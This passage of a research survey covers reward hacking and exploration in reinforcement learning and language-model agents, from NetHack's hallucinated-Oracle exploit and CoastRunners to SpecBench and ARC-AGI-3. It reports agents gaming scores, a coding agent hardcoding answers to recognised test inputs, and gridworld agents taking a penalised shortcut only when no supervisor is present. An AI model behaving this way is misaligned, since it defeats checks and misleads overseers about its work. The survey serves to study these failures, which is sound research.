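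Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to "You descend the stairs" and 0 to "It's solid stone". These scores imply a probability of 0.88 that the stairs message is preferred. If the language model also chose the stairs, the loss is 0.13. If it chose the stone, the loss is 2.13, and reducing it moves the two scores closer together and then reverses their order. If it chose neither, the loss is 1.13, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if both messages had the same score.

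Third, an agent trains on this reward, either alone or added to the reward from the task:

$$r_{\text{effective}} = \alpha_1 r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2 r.$$

Before this step, the researchers set the reward for the lower-rated half of messages to zero. They also divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game, so a message's second appearance earned an eighth as much as its first. Without this division, the agent got stuck in endless loops. The language model rated messages about handling armour and weapons highly, as a good player would, but the agent's controls did not include the commands for using them.

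### Better play on most tasks

Klissarov and his co-authors compared Motif with an agent trained only on the task's reward and with one that also received an RND bonus, in ten runs each. An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself, and combining the two rewards gave the best result. On tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level, Motif made significant progress while the two comparison agents never succeeded. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, RND ended up slightly ahead.

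The agents also played differently. Those trained on the score rushed downwards before they were strong enough to survive. They also killed their pet, a kitten or small dog that accompanies the player, in 99.4% of games. The kill earns points, and a dead pet can no longer take kills from the player. Agents trained on Motif's reward scored higher but killed the pet in only 33.4% of games, although this figure varied widely between runs. If the designers wanted the agent to play as people do, killing the pet is an exploit, and researchers could not have detected it from the score alone because it raises the score.

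Motif's reward had similar faults when the prompt was too blunt. A prompt to prefer agents that engage in combat led the language model to produce a reward that encouraged the agent to attack its pet.

### The hallucinated Oracle

On the Oracle task, agents trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games. (Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, give 40%.) Nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. But Klissarov and his colleagues watched the agents play and found that they almost never went past the first level, where the Oracle cannot appear.

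It had learned the following routine:

1. Survive on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appears. This is one of hundreds of kinds of monster.
2. Kill the mold.
3. Eat its corpse at once, which makes the character hallucinate.
4. Find another monster and stay close to it without attacking, even if it attacks first.
5. Wait. To a hallucinating character, monsters keep changing their appearance, and sooner or later one may look like the Oracle.

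The check then ends the task as a success.

The fourth step requires the agent to leave a monster alive, although it had learned to attack monsters. A rough calculation shows why waiting helps. Suppose one monster stands next to the agent, and each turn the display shows it as one of 500 creatures picked at random. The chance that it appears as the Oracle at least once is $1 - 0.998^{20}$, or about 4%, in 20 turns, and about 33% in 200 turns. If the agent kills the monster, it has to find another before it can see the Oracle this way.

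The paper does not report how many successes came from hallucination, but since the agent almost never left the first level, nearly all of them must have. The researchers then corrected the check to accept the Oracle only if the character is not hallucinating, and named the new version "oracle-sober". With both rewards, Motif still found the real Oracle in some games, though less often than it had passed the faulty check.

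| Training on the Oracle task | Result |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | no meaningful progress |
| Task reward and RND | no meaningful progress |
| Task reward and Motif, standard prompt | about 30% success, almost all on the first level |
| Task reward and Motif, reworded prompt | agent goes down to find the Oracle |
| Corrected task reward and Motif | real successes, at a lower rate |

The reworded prompt produced the strangest result. It was meant to elicit nearly the same judgement as the standard prompt, but it called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and included an instruction for the language model to comment on its uncertainty. The task still used the faulty check, yet the agent trained with this prompt learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. The choice of prompt made no significant difference on the score task, so a researcher who tested only that task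 would have thought the two prompts interchangeable.

The fault also only partly resembles the corridor examples. Finding the real Oracle earns the same reward as hallucinating her, so an agent that could reach her every time would lose little by doing so. For an agent that usually dies on the way, hallucinating her earns more on average. Suppose one policy finds the real Oracle in 10% of games and another hallucinates her in 30%. The task gave 50 points in these experiments, so the first policy averages 5 points and the second 15, although the second never does what the designers wanted. This makes them a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition. It is unclear which route a much stronger agent would choose.

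### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and his colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for when an agent trained on the sum of two rewards can behave badly even though each reward alone leads to acceptable behaviour. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone played carefully and in a fairly human way, and agents hallucinated only when that reward was added to the Oracle reward. The researchers suspect that the same thing could happen elsewhere, for example in chatbots.

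The description is accurate, but it makes the two rewards look equally responsible. The agent trained on the Oracle reward alone behaved acceptably only because it almost never received that reward, so it had no chance to learn the exploit. The mistake was in the check from the start, and Motif produced an agent that could survive long enough to benefit from it. The Motif paper makes the same point when it states that the intrinsic reward creates new capabilities. Correcting the check removed the exploit without any change to Motif.

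Motif's reward may have helped more directly too. Its highest-rated messages include several about killing monsters and two offering the player a corpse to eat. An agent that collects such messages will kill and eat many things, and some of them will be yellow molds. After that, the task reward could outweigh Motif's. The task reward had a weight of 10 in these experiments and Motif's reward a weight of 0.1, so one sighting of the Oracle added 500 to the total, while a message two standard deviations above the average added 0.2.

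Researchers could test whether composition is necessary by training an equally skilled agent, such as one that has already learned to survive, on the faulty Oracle reward alone. If it also learned to hallucinate, the cause would be skill combined with a faulty check, and any other way of acquiring the skill would be just as risky. Klissarov and his co-authors did not run this test. The agent trained with the reworded prompt was competent and still took the intended route, which suggests that skill alone doesn't determine whether an agent uses the trick. But that agent may not have found the trick before it learned to descend.

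### Could earlier agents have found it?

The rules did not prevent the agents that Küttler and his co-authors trained in 2020 from killing a mold and eating it, since they could move, search, kick and eat. Some earlier agents must have hallucinated, because one of the lowest-rated messages in Motif's data is "Everything looks SO boring now", which NetHack displays when a hallucination wears off. That data came from agents trained on the game score, which does not depend on what a monster looks like.

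Agents on the Oracle task had a reason to carry out the routine, but they would have had to complete all of it by accident before they could learn from it. Most died too early. Valkyries lasted longest, at about 1,300 turns on average, but the routine can take thousands. The one valkyrie that passed the check in 2020 may have found the real Oracle or a hallucinated one, because the check would have accepted either.

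Dharna and colleagues also conclude that earlier algorithms missed the exploit because their search was weaker. Three years of failures on this task were therefore not evidence of whether the check was sound. The first method good enough to test the check found the exploit, and its success rate looked like a breakthrough until someone watched the games.

### What counts as progress in NetHack

Küttler and his co-authors recommended the game score as a measure of progress for now, though they noted that expert players can win while keeping their score as low as possible. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* makes a stronger objection. Monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can collect points forever by staying on an easy level, and an agent that maximises its score never wins. By the definition used here, the score is misspecified, much like a score that rewards Joe for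 staying in the treasure room.

The post proposes rewarding each newly seen square of the dungeon instead, because the number of squares is finite and an agent has to go deeper to see more of them. The agents trained for the post got significantly further with this reward. In the 2020 experiments, it made little difference for three of the four characters. Monks, for example, reached level 5.3 on average when rewarded for new squares and 5.4 when rewarded for score.

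Many researchers now evaluate agents with a measure from *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models. It uses how deep the agent got and how experienced its character became to estimate how often human players who reached the same point went on to win. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language agents on the score but also reports this measure, because a higher score does not always mean progress towards winning. Pet killing would still go unnoticed, since neither number depends on it.

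### The first wins

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that the language model GPT-6 Astra won the game in September 2026. It won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, playing a dwarven valkyrie on a public server. As far as Kenny knows, no language-model agent had won before. In January he had watched models struggle and had concluded that a person would need to design their tools with great care. Astra wrote its own tools, and Kenny did not write or read any of the code. It could also consult outside material, including NetHack's source code. Two months before the win, *PRO-LONG* (2026) was still reporting gains on NetHack from giving a coding agent a log of its earlier play.

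*Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that two hand-written bots had beaten an earlier version of the game before Astra won. SWAGGINZZZ won in 2019 by predicting and manipulating the game's random numbers, and BotHack grew strong by creating and killing endless black puddings. NetHack's developers removed both tricks. The bots had the correct objective, an actual win, but still exploited flaws in the environment.

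Ryan and his co-authors work at Antithesis, a company that tests software by searching through the states a program can reach. In November 2026 they reported that their system finds a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80% of NetHack's random seeds, with a median time of under two minutes for those seeds. A search that can explore one fixed game at length can therefore succeed even though NetHack generates new levels for every game, but the path it finds wins only in the dungeon where the system found it.

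Neither result meets the standard that Küttler and his co-authors set in 2020, which they thought was out of reach for the foreseeable future. They would consider NetHack solved when a trained agent wins ten games in a row with random characters in dungeons it has not seen, without reloading saved games during the test. Astra won one game in three with a character that suits beginners. Antithesis's system handles far more dungeons, but it searches each one for a winning path instead of playing it once.

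## Boat racing, Q*bert and test worlds with a hidden second score

In hard-exploration games, a scoring fault can go unnoticed for years because no agent gets far enough to benefit from it. Other games give points from the first few seconds, so agents can run into scoring faults much sooner. Researchers have also built test worlds with a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted.

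### The boat that never finished

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the behavior of an agent trained on this score.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It drove in a large circle, timing its laps to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. According to Clark and Amodei, circling earns more than a boat can get by completing the course normally. The score is therefore misspecified, like the reward for the coin in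 version C of the corridor.

OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games because its researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. The agent outscored people without finishing the race, so a table of scores would have ranked it above them. Anyone who watched it play could see the problem, because people know that the goal of a race is to finish it.

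Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) treat the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, much like the reward that led a simulated cyclist to circle its goal. In OpenAI's account, though, the points were the game's own score, not a reward the researchers had added to help the agent learn.

Clark and Amodei suggest learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's play, or training the agent on many similar games so that it learns what their goal usually is. Each method adds information that the score lacks about the purpose of a race.

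### Which solution comes first

Suppose each attempt at a task finds an exploit with probability $p$ and the intended solution with probability $q$, and no attempt finds both. The exploit comes first on attempt $n$ if the previous $n-1$ attempts found nothing, so the probability that it comes first at all is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (1-p-q)^{n-1}\,p = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.000001$, this is 99.9%. The agent finds something after about 1,000 attempts on average, whereas the intended solution alone would take a million.

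The order matters because most agents repeat whatever has earned reward. Once an agent has found the exploit, it spends more of its attempts on it and fewer on anything else, so $q$ falls further. Further search helps only if the intended solution earns more reward than the exploit, as in version B of the corridor.

Montezuma's Revenge differs from this example because its main exploit, the treasure room curse, lies at the end of the first level. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt reaches the treasure room, $a$ the chance that Joe then sets off the curse, and $b$ the chance that he goes on to the next level. Then $p = sa$ and $q = sb$, and

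$$\frac{p}{p+q} = \frac{sa}{sa+sb} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The difficulty of the level, $s$, cancels out, so it does not affect whether the exploit or the next level comes first, but it delays both. If $s$ is one in a million, $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.9, the curse comes first only 10% of the time, and it takes a million attempts on average to see either. An agent had to solve much of the game before its behaviour could reveal anything about the curse. In CoastRunners, the boat could reach the targets without solving anything comparable first, although Clark and Amodei do not report how early in training the circling began.

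### A million points in Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the player has to change them all without being caught by an enemy. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that improves a neural network by random variation and selection.

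Their network had about 1.7 million weights, written together as $\theta$. In each round they made 798 copies, added random noise $\epsilon$ to the weights of each copy and let every copy play one game. They then moved the network towards the 50 copies with the highest scores:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the steps and $w_j$ is the weight given to the copy ranked $j$. The best copy gets 8.2% of the total weight and the fiftieth gets 0.02%. The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that wins by a million points has no more influence than one that wins by ten.

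The researchers trained three networks per game, each for ten hours on 400 processors, and tested each network on 30 plays of its game. They did the same with their own version of a newer evolution strategy from OpenAI. The table gives average Q\*bert scores with standard deviations.

| Run, by rank | Evolution strategy from the 1970s | OpenAI's evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
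| Middle | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Worst | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The figure of 263,242 comes from a bug. The agent completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The platforms start to blink, the game does not move on to the second level, and the agent quickly collects close to a million points before the time limit. The researchers did not know why this happened. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, commented in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that it "certainly doesn't look right", though he did not know the code of the version the researchers used.

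The trick worked in only eight of the 30 test games. Eight scores of about 980,000 points and 22 of a few thousand give almost exactly the published average and standard deviation, so the average is not close to any single game's score. The test games differed only in a short random wait at the start, but that was enough to make the same network fail to trigger the bug in most of them.

Another network found a loop that needed no bug. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life to replace the one it had just lost. The agent kept doing this instead of trying to complete the level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found both tricks by watching the agents play. Counting completed levels would also have pointed to them, because both agents stopped finishing levels.

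Like the treasure room curse, the scoring bug can be reached only after finishing the first level. But the first level of Q\*bert is much easier, so a simple algorithm could finish it in hours. At an earlier checkpoint, after at most two hours of training, the best of the three runs averaged 8,000 points, which suggests that the algorithm began exploiting the bug later.

### A score the agent cannot see

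OpenAI discovered the circling boat by accident. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) set out to produce such failures under controlled conditions. They built grid worlds of at most ten by ten squares, in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. Each world has a reward $R$, which the agent receives, and a performance function $R^*$, which only the researchers see. The two deliberately differ in some worlds and are the same in others, where the difficulty lies elsewhere.

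One of these worlds is a simplified CoastRunners. The boat moves around a ring of eight squares, four of which carry an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point per step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The hidden performance function measures the boat's net clockwise travel.

A boat that sails around the ring enters an arrow square on every second step, so its rewards alternate between +2 and −1. In 100 steps it completes 12 laps and earns 50 points. A boat that repeatedly enters one arrow square and steps back gets the same alternating rewards, so it also earns 50 points in 100 steps without completing a lap.

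The two policies earn the same reward under $R$, so the reward doesn't favor laps. After entering an arrow square, the agent can go on or step back, and the next reward is two steps away either way. If training chose between these moves at random, with equal probability, at each of the four arrows, only one policy in 16 would go on at all four. The other 15 would get stuck, so $p/(p+q)$ would be about 94%.

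Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with 20 random seeds each and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. In the boat race, both algorithms learned to earn a high reward by going back and forth but did poorly on the hidden measure. The same happened in three other worlds. In one, the agent earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it learned to stand on a square that puts a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered.

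Leike and colleagues deliberately judge an agent by a measure it never receives, because people who deploy agents care about results that their written reward leaves out. They give this reason in reply to the possible objection that such a test is unfair. They also point out that an agent gains by overcoming the difficulty when the reward is right but hard to earn, whereas it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. In hard exploration the reward is right but hard to earn, which helps explain why progress was so easy to measure by the score alone.

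### The same worlds with language models

Researchers still use these worlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests language-model agents on five of them and adds five text versions set in realistic work, such as a database migration. For *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao converted all of the original worlds to text. They first tested large models without further training, in games of 50 steps, and then trained smaller models on the visible reward. Their boat race results show that the visible reward reveals little.

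| Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the task | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the task | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion weights, trained on the reward | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps and came close to the maximum hidden score of about 50. The trained models stepped back and forth on one arrow square, but the visible rewards differ by only two points. GPT-5-mini also fell into the back-and-forth loop, but its prompt had not explained the goal or the reward rules, so this is weaker evidence of an exploit. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

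Çağatan and Zhao attribute the trained models' failures to exploration, because the models find some reward at once and settle on it before trying anything else. This explanation fits the order in which the models discover behaviors. But in the boat race a lap gives no more reward than the loop, so even a model that discovered laps would have no incentive to switch.

The explanation fits even less well in a world called Absent Supervisor. The short path to the goal crosses a square that loses the agent 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, as one is in half the games. The hidden measure always subtracts the 30 points. An agent that crosses the square whenever it is unsupervised should therefore average 15 points more on the visible reward than on the hidden one. The trained model with 14 billion weights earned about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones, and two of the three runs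 with 7 billion weights earned about 25 and 10. Prompts that urged a model to explore only delayed the shortcut. Better exploration should not be expected to remove it, since the safe path takes more steps and so earns less visible reward when the agent is unsupervised.

Exploration was the obstacle in Island Navigation, where the visible and hidden scores are the same. The agent loses a point per step until the game ends, either when it reaches the goal or when it falls into the water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water because they lost fewer points by dying quickly than by wandering. The reward is deceptive, much like the penalties in Pitfall. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal reliably. A single run is weak evidence, but no model of any size overcame the fault in the boat race.

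### Nine wrong rewards and stronger agents

Pan and colleagues also separated the written reward from the intended one in their experiments with deliberately wrong rewards, which included the car that parked on a motorway ramp. They made their agents stronger mainly by enlarging the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting. The table lists all nine wrong rewards and what happened to the intended reward as the networks grew.

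| Setting | Fault in the written reward | Intended reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | too little weight on health | no | no |
| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes | yes |
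| River Raid | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| River Raid | added penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Blood glucose | health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

The written reward generally rose with network size, whether the intended reward rose or fell. In the River Raid experiment that penalised shooting, larger networks shot less but flew better, survived much longer and passed more checkpoints, so their game scores, which were the intended reward in that experiment, went up.

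Pan and colleagues also found that whether a stronger agent does harm can depend on how it is made stronger. When the reward in River Raid gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training eventually did. Both rewards improved at first, so a researcher who stopped training early would have concluded that the reward was fine.

Comparing the two rewards on ordinary behaviour also didn't give much warning. The written and intended rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even for agents that ended up doing badly on the intended one. The correlation was generally lower at the end of training than early on, before the agent had learned to exploit the difference between the two rewards.

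*Correlated Proxies* later reran three of these settings and the tomato world with somewhat different rewards. The table gives the median intended reward over five runs in each setting. The ordinary policy is a plausible starting point, such as a model of human driving.

| Setting | Ordinary policy | Trained on written reward | Trained on written reward but kept close to ordinary policy | Trained on intended reward |
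|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the written reward alone did worse than the ordinary policy every time. The remedy in the fourth column penalizes the agent for visiting situations that the ordinary policy rarely visits. *Correlated Proxies* proves that this can guarantee a result no worse than the ordinary policy's if the written and intended rewards are correlated under that policy and the penalty is strong enough.

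A novelty bonus has the opposite effect to this penalty, because it rewards the agent for reaching rare situations. The penalty works in traffic because it keeps the agent close to human driving, which is already fairly good. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent kept close to random play would never leave the first room, so the method is of little use there without a better policy to start from.

### Hidden tests and planted exploits

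Newer benchmarks apply the idea of a second score to AI systems that write software. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a program that reads a data format to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows, and the hidden tests used both in one query. The researchers measured

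$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

the difference between the shares of tests passed.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so their scores on those tests barely differed. With Claude Code as the agent, the gap between visible and hidden test scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. Larger tasks had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and looked up the answers.

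Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the reward hacking gap, but it also includes failures that involve no cheating. An agent that builds each feature properly but cannot make them work together gets the same $\Delta$ as one that cheats. The gap is better read as how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, but the two benchmarks differ in what a perfect visible score requires. In SpecBench, a correct program passes both sets of tests, so an agent loses nothing by doing the job properly, and a stronger model is more likely to manage it. In Pan's traffic setting, the strongest driver could raise the average speed further by leaving its passengers stuck. Readers can't tell which situation applies from the visible score alone.

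In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games so that they could easily count how often language models used them. Each game came with a set of files, some of which contained the solution or revealed a bug in the game's code, and a program recorded whenever a model used one of these exploits. The 12 models did so in an average of 17% of test runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

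Most models cheated more as the games got harder, for instance when the word game Wordle allowed fewer guesses. This is what $p/(p+q)$ predicts if $p$ stays the same and $q$ falls. With $p = 0.05$, the exploit comes first 10% of the time when $q = 0.45$ and half the time when $q = 0.05$. But a harder game may also raise $p$, because a language model doesn't find files purely by chance and may be more inclined to look for them when the game is hard. In a test with ten games in a row, a model that had used an exploit once almost always used it again.

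Other benchmarks report very different rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven agents to be reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model given further reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives their exploit rates as 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. It warns against pooling results from different tasks or using them to infer a general effect of model size. The comparison between V3 and R1-Zero is more informative than the differences between benchmarks, though it covers only one pair of models.

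### Choosing the second score

Researchers also have to choose the second score, and two groups can choose differently. In Pan and colleagues' study of a glucose simulator, the written reward was the patient's health risk and the intended reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the risk but cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. *Correlated Proxies* used the same simulator, but made health the intended reward and used a written reward that put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that spends freely to keep the patient healthy therefore does badly on the intended reward in the first study and well in the second.

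A second score also detects only what its designers thought to measure. Roth and colleagues' program records the exploits they planted, and would have missed an unexpected one like the blinking platforms in Q\*bert. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a set of tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove there is none.

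## Language-model agents on tasks with rare rewards

Researchers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer passes and 0 if it fails. A solution can run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), with no reward until the end. If the problem is too hard, every attempt fails and the model has nothing to learn from, as happened to DQN in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

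A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the rewards within that group of attempts. In the simplest form of GRPO, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a single pass among 16 attempts has an advantage of 15/16, and each failure has −1/16. If all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The probability of this is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%, for a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts, and about 98% for one that it solves once in 1,000.

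### Restarting from uncertain points

Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, adapted Go-Explore's idea of returning before exploring to this kind of training. Their method, FR3E, works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete solution.
2. FR3E measures how uncertain the model was at each token about what to write next.
3. It cuts the solution at the most uncertain tokens.
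4. The model writes several new endings from each cut.
5. FR3E records the share of endings that pass as the value of the cut, and the model trains on the endings.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v),$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to $v$ as the next token. If two tokens are equally likely, $H$ is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, $H$ is 0.06.

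A language model's state is just the problem and the text so far, and the model can continue from any point in a text. The dispute over saved states in Atari therefore doesn't arise here.

The values help to locate the steps that mattered. If 25% of endings pass from one cut and 75% from the next, the text between them probably contains a useful step. GRPO alone would miss this, because it gives every token in an attempt the same credit. FR3E also multiplies the advantages at cut $j$ by

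$$\alpha_j = e^{-(V_j - V_{j-1})},$$

where $V_j$ is the value of the cut. In this example $\alpha_j$ is 0.61. If the value had fallen from 75% to 25%, it would be 1.65. The model thus learns less from stretches that went well, which is meant to keep it from settling on one approach too early.

Zheng and his co-authors compared FR3E with GRPO++, an improved version of GRPO, on three models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, a 30-problem contest for high-school students, and the average over eight mathematics benchmarks, including AIME.

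| Model | AIME, GRPO++ | AIME, FR3E | Average, GRPO++ | Average, FR3E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 | 25.2 | 54.3 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.1 | 40.2 | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.1 | 39.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

The largest gain on AIME is about two more problems out of 30. Some of it may come from extra computation, since the researchers could not match the computation used for partial solutions to that used for complete ones. FR3E did reduce the number of groups in which every attempt failed.

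But FR3E does not help in the hardest case, when every initial attempt at a problem fails, because it discards any problem on which all the initial attempts get the same reward. Go-Explore could move from room to room while the score was still zero, because it counted a new room as progress. FR3E has no such measure, so it needs at least one correct initial answer.

### Letting a model choose where to explore

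Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, kept Go-Explore's archive but replaced its handwritten rules with the judgement of a language model, GPT-4. The model repeats three steps:

1. It reads a list of the stored states and picks the most promising one.
2. It explores from there, choosing each action with a reminder of what it has already tried in that state.
3. It decides which of the new states are "interestingly new" and should go into the archive.

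Lu and his co-authors tested the method on several kinds of task. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13 in $(10-4)\times(13-9)$. In BabyAI, an agent follows instructions such as putting one object next to another in a grid world that it can only partly see. The TextWorld games are set in a maze of rooms described in text. The table gives success rates for the full method and for versions with parts removed.

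| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, "put next to" | TextWorld, Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state stored | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| No record of actions tried | 33% | 72% | 72% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Original Go-Explore rules | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing sensible actions mattered most in the two longer games. Random joystick movements can carry Joe into a new room, but an agent that issues random text commands will rarely cook a meal. The comparison with the original Go-Explore also gave agents only 250 steps in BabyAI, whereas the original method took millions or billions of steps on Atari. GPT-4 can manage with so few because it had already learned in training what keys, doors and ovens are for.

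The Game of 24 is a weak test of exploration because, by the researchers' count, it has at most 1,152 sequences to try. A simple exhaustive search is certain to succeed, although Intelligent Go-Explore was 70.8% faster than the best such search. TextWorld's Coin Collector, in which the agent has to find a coin in a maze, is closer to a hard-exploration task. Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method tested that found the coin.

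Motif turned a language model's judgements into extra reward, whereas Intelligent Go-Explore uses such judgements only to direct the search, so the task's own test of success doesn't change. Lu and his co-authors suggest that a prompt could also steer the search away from unsafe behaviour, but they did not test this. Their method relies on restoring saved states and produces solutions rather than a trained policy.

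### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects and similarities to existing games, and checked that people could solve every game.

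The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 are hard-exploration tasks by design. The foundation required that a million random actions complete no level after the first. The benchmark also penalises brute force by scoring agents on how many actions they need compared with people. An agent that searched for millions of frames, as Go-Explore did on Atari, would score close to zero even if it finished every game. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so an agent gains by thinking before it acts.

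An earlier preview of the benchmark allowed more brute-force search. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), agents could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. The organisers ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties.

When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives those announced on 4 December. The table lists each model's best score in two setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves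 and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and used them to plan. In the standard setup, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The cost of the test fell from about \$48,000 to \$26,000 because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

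Memory made a large difference for other models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 to preserving its reasoning and condensing its history. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for an agent system built around Claude Opus 5, whose baseline score was 30%. Go-Explore's archive was designed to prevent a similar kind of forgetting, called detachment, in which an agent loses track of promising places. But an agent that forgets its reasoning also loses its understanding of the rules, so these scores do not measure the effect on exploration alone.

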